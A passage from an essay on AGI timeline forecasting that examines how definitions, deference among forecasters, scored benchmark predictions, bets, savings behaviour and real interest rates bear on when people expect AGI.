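Cotra also observes that people who expect AGI within one or two years are more likely than others to have a weaker kind of AGI in mind. This makes their dates look more extreme than they are. It also makes them seem to expect a long delay between AGI and superintelligence, when part of that delay is the time between their kind of AGI and a more demanding one.

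The effect of definitions is clearest when the same group answers several questions. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a later survey, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which Hadshar reports was defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or that changes the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance of world economic growth exceeding 15% in some year by 2070. If the three milestones were the same, the later deadline should not have lowered the probability. Some of the difference may come from who answered or how carefully, since more superforecasters took the later survey and it offered no reward for accuracy.

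The 2026 panel's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labor. A system that surpassed accountants, lawyers and programmers but not psychotherapists wouldn't qualify. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report instead describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which requires more skill but allows some exceptions.

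Panelists also had to predict when most of them would agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could come after AGI arrives. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, which measures forecasts professionally, has misread answers to this kind of question. An earlier report, repeated in the institute's forum introduction to the panel, presented predictions about other panelists' judgments as ordinary probabilities. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out.

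A demanding definition can't explain the whole gap, though. Kokotajlo's median is around the first half of 2029 for AI at least as good as the best human experts at practically every cognitive task, a skill threshold at least as high as the panel's. The panel's requirements about price and agreement might delay its date by a few years, but it's hard to see them delaying it by two decades. He and the typical panelist therefore disagree about what AI will be able to do and when. Whether the same holds for the summit's median of 2033 depends on how good an AI its participants had in mind.

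### How beliefs spread

Even if 59 leaders agree, they may not have formed their opinions independently. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. The two most common answers were "myself" and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

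The people who ran the survey warned that their respondents probably weren't typical and that the line between deferring and thinking for oneself is vague. Some who answered "myself" may have started from someone else's model and changed a number or two. A commenter suspected that people like to say, even to themselves, that they have their own view.

One trusted person's change of mind can therefore move a whole community. When Ajeya Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, some of the tournament's teams cited it as a reason to expect AGI sooner, according to notes Hadshar collected. They also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users may have been reading Cotra too. In the AI Futures Project's record of his estimates, Lifland lists "further digesting Ajeya's update" as one possible reason his median had fallen to 2038 by January 2024. Someone who heard from Cotra, Lifland and a tournament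 team would seem to have three separate opinions in favor of earlier dates, but the other two may depend partly on Cotra's.

People can find it hard to notice when they are deferring to an expert. In a comment on Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a reader argued that when an expert gives technical reasons for a date, the listener may think the reasons persuaded her when she has just trusted the expert. Clarke admitted to having done this often. A simple test would be to ask the listener whether her date would change if one of the reasons turned out to be false. If it wouldn't, that reason had little influence on her belief.

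Deferring to peers may be reasonable. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both the worried participants and the skeptics would learn the most from a few things, one of which was whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The researchers thought it more likely that participants trusted their peers' reasoning, and so would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. But participants might also just follow their friends, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

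Lifland's remark about spending time around people with shorter timelines leaves the same question open. He mentions those people but not the assumption he worked under, which fits deferring to colleagues or learning from their arguments better than it fits drift. But he no longer remembers enough to be sure.

Some of Lifland's other revisions have clearer causes. In July 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 in response to a scored forecasting error, admitting that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" AI's progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. In April 2025, two versions of his team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for AI that surpasses human programmers. Lifland stayed at 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong and other approaches gave later dates. If he were simply following his colleagues, he would probably have moved closer to 2027.

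A chart of the AGI dates that well-known forecasters stated between 2023 and 2026 shows that the dates moved together. They moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, all but one of the forecasters who changed their dates moved them later. Everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. If the forecasters' beliefs had been drifting toward an early planning date, or if they had a steady motive to keep their dates early, they should not have moved them later in 2025. Shared news about AI would produce this pattern, but so would forecasters following one another.

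### Scored forecasts

If working in AI safety, or gaining from early dates, distorts people's judgment, they should also predict smaller advances too early. The 2022 tournament provides one way to check, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI advanced faster than either group expected. On four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

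On each of the four benchmarks, the experts gave a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Favoring the experts by a factor of two to four is therefore more realistic than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent.

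The climate questions are a reason to be cautious about even that conclusion. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts may generally expect too much progress in their own field, and the AI experts may have looked perceptive because AI happened to advance quickly. Across all the questions with answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

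Another set of forecasts comes from people closer to the AI safety community. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people predicted what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the survey's organizers and the AI Futures Project. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

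| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
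| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

As a group, the forecasters did not overestimate progress. They were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, and they predicted only about half the actual revenue. They most clearly overestimated how worried the public would be. People who are very worried about AI might well overestimate how many others share their worry, but Epoch AI's author suggests instead that technologists overrate the importance of their technology.

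Epoch AI also compared the forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 with the rest. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Its average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the rest (higher is better). This gap is tiny, since individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. If motives or drift distorted the first group's dates, they didn't noticeably distort its one-year forecasts. However, the forecasters were volunteers, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter, and many may not have had a plan or job that depended on an early date.

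The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may also prove too cautious about 2026. In the spring they predicted how long the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success would be by the end of the year, on METR's measure, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was 18 minutes below the median with more than seven months of the year left.

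The scored forecasts are evidence against the claim that people who expect fast progress are fooling themselves about the near future. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because two people can make the same benchmark forecasts and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmark scores track progress toward AGI. If both predict 40% on FrontierMath and the result is 40.7%, both were close, and the result gives no reason to prefer either one's date for AGI.

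Benchmark tasks also differ from most work. The problems in RE-Bench are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves enormous programs and many parallel tasks. An AI system can therefore beat a human expert on the test without being able to do that expert's job. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness, and the forecasters underestimated it badly, but companies can pay a lot for AI that still needs human supervision.

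Among participants in the 2022 tournament, Forecasting Research Institute staff found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions that had been resolved and estimates of existential risk by 2100. The comparison used risks rather than AGI dates, but it is a reason not to treat a good year of forecasting AI benchmarks as proof that someone's median date for AGI is reliable.

### Bets and savings

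People sometimes say that anyone who really believes in early AGI should bet on it. A commenter on a copy of a Planned Obsolescence post in which Cotra discussed her forecasts for 2025 offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He asked whether any bet would be good for both of them "under our own views", given that he could invest his money and she could take out loans. These conditions make such a bet hard to find.

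For the researcher with a 20% credence in AGI by the end of 2028, a bet is fair if she pays $1,000 when AGI doesn't arrive in time and receives $4,000 when it does, because 0.2 × $4,000 equals 0.8 × $1,000. But AGI might make her rich, or kill her before she can spend the winnings. If she expects money to be worth half as much to her after AGI, she needs $8,000 to break even. Someone who saw her turn down $7,000, and assumed she valued money equally in both cases, would conclude that her credence was below 12.5%.

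To avoid this problem, the skeptic can pay her $1,000 now, which she repays with a premium in 2029 if there is no AGI. However, if she thinks money will be worthless to her after AGI, a bank loan is just as good, since she won't mind owing the bank either. Suppose the bank charges 8% a year and the skeptic could earn 6% by investing. She will accept the bet only if it costs her less than 8% a year, and he will offer it only if it earns him more than 6%, plus something for the risk that she won't pay. They would agree on about the same premium whether her credence was 20% or 80%, because her credence mainly affects whether she wants to borrow at all.

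People can also make or refuse bets for reasons other than their beliefs. The head of an organization whose donors admire conviction may bet a thousand dollars for the publicity, and a researcher who hates losing in public may refuse a bet she expects to win. Registered forecasts avoid some of these problems. Cotra recorded her predictions for 2025 in December 2024 and came third among the 421 forecasters whose results Epoch AI analyzed. She didn't have to work out what a dollar would be worth to her after AGI, but she did risk her reputation.

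How people save is similarly hard to interpret, because people who all think AGI 50% likely within three years could sensibly save in different ways. In 2024 Kokotajlo expected to need his money within three years because AGI might arrive by then, which looked like good evidence that he believed it. Someone with the same credence might instead save as much as possible now and buy shares, because she expects AGI to make her labor worthless while the owners of companies grow rich. A third person might save normally because she has children and couldn't bear to be poor if AGI came late.

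### What interest rates imply

In 2023, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish applied this kind of reasoning to investors as a whole. They argued that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, and with fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Long-term real rates were low, so they concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI in the next few decades, whether good or bad for humanity.

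A standard approximation in economics gives the real interest rate as

r = ρ + δ + θ × g

where ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly risk of death for everyone, g is the expected growth of their spending, and θ is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they spend more. Suppose ρ is 1%, δ is zero, g is 2% and θ is 1, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The real rate is then about 3%.

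If everyone came to think there was a 20% chance that AI would let them spend ten times as much in ten years as they do today, the ten-year rate would rise to about 5%. An extra dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to them if they became that rich, and the rate reflects the average over both possibilities. If people instead saw a 20% chance that AI would have killed everyone by then, the rate would rise to slightly more than 5%. So if most investors thought there was even a modest chance of either outcome, it should noticeably affect long-term interest rates.

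The argument is about what investors believe, and they may be wrong. One critic of early dates cited financial markets as one reason to predict no AGI by 2030. That is a good reason only if many investors have studied the question. If most haven't, the few who have can't easily correct the price, because the market for government debt is enormous. They can profit by betting on higher rates, but only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. A fund manager who is right about AGI but bets five years too early may lose her clients before other investors come to agree with her.

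The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In the same example, suppose people see a 20% chance that in ten years AI will have taken their jobs and halved what they can spend. If that happened, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them as it is now. They would therefore save more today, and the real rate would fall from 3% to about 0.5%. Low rates could mean that investors don't expect powerful AI, or that many of them do and are afraid of losing their income.

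Investors might also believe in early AGI without expecting it to change much. The skeptics Cotra describes think AI could soon match human scientists and still add only half a percentage point to economic growth. If growth were 2.5% instead of 2%, the formula would give a real rate of 3.5%. Nobody could confidently attribute a change that small to AI, since government borrowing and central bank decisions often move rates by more.
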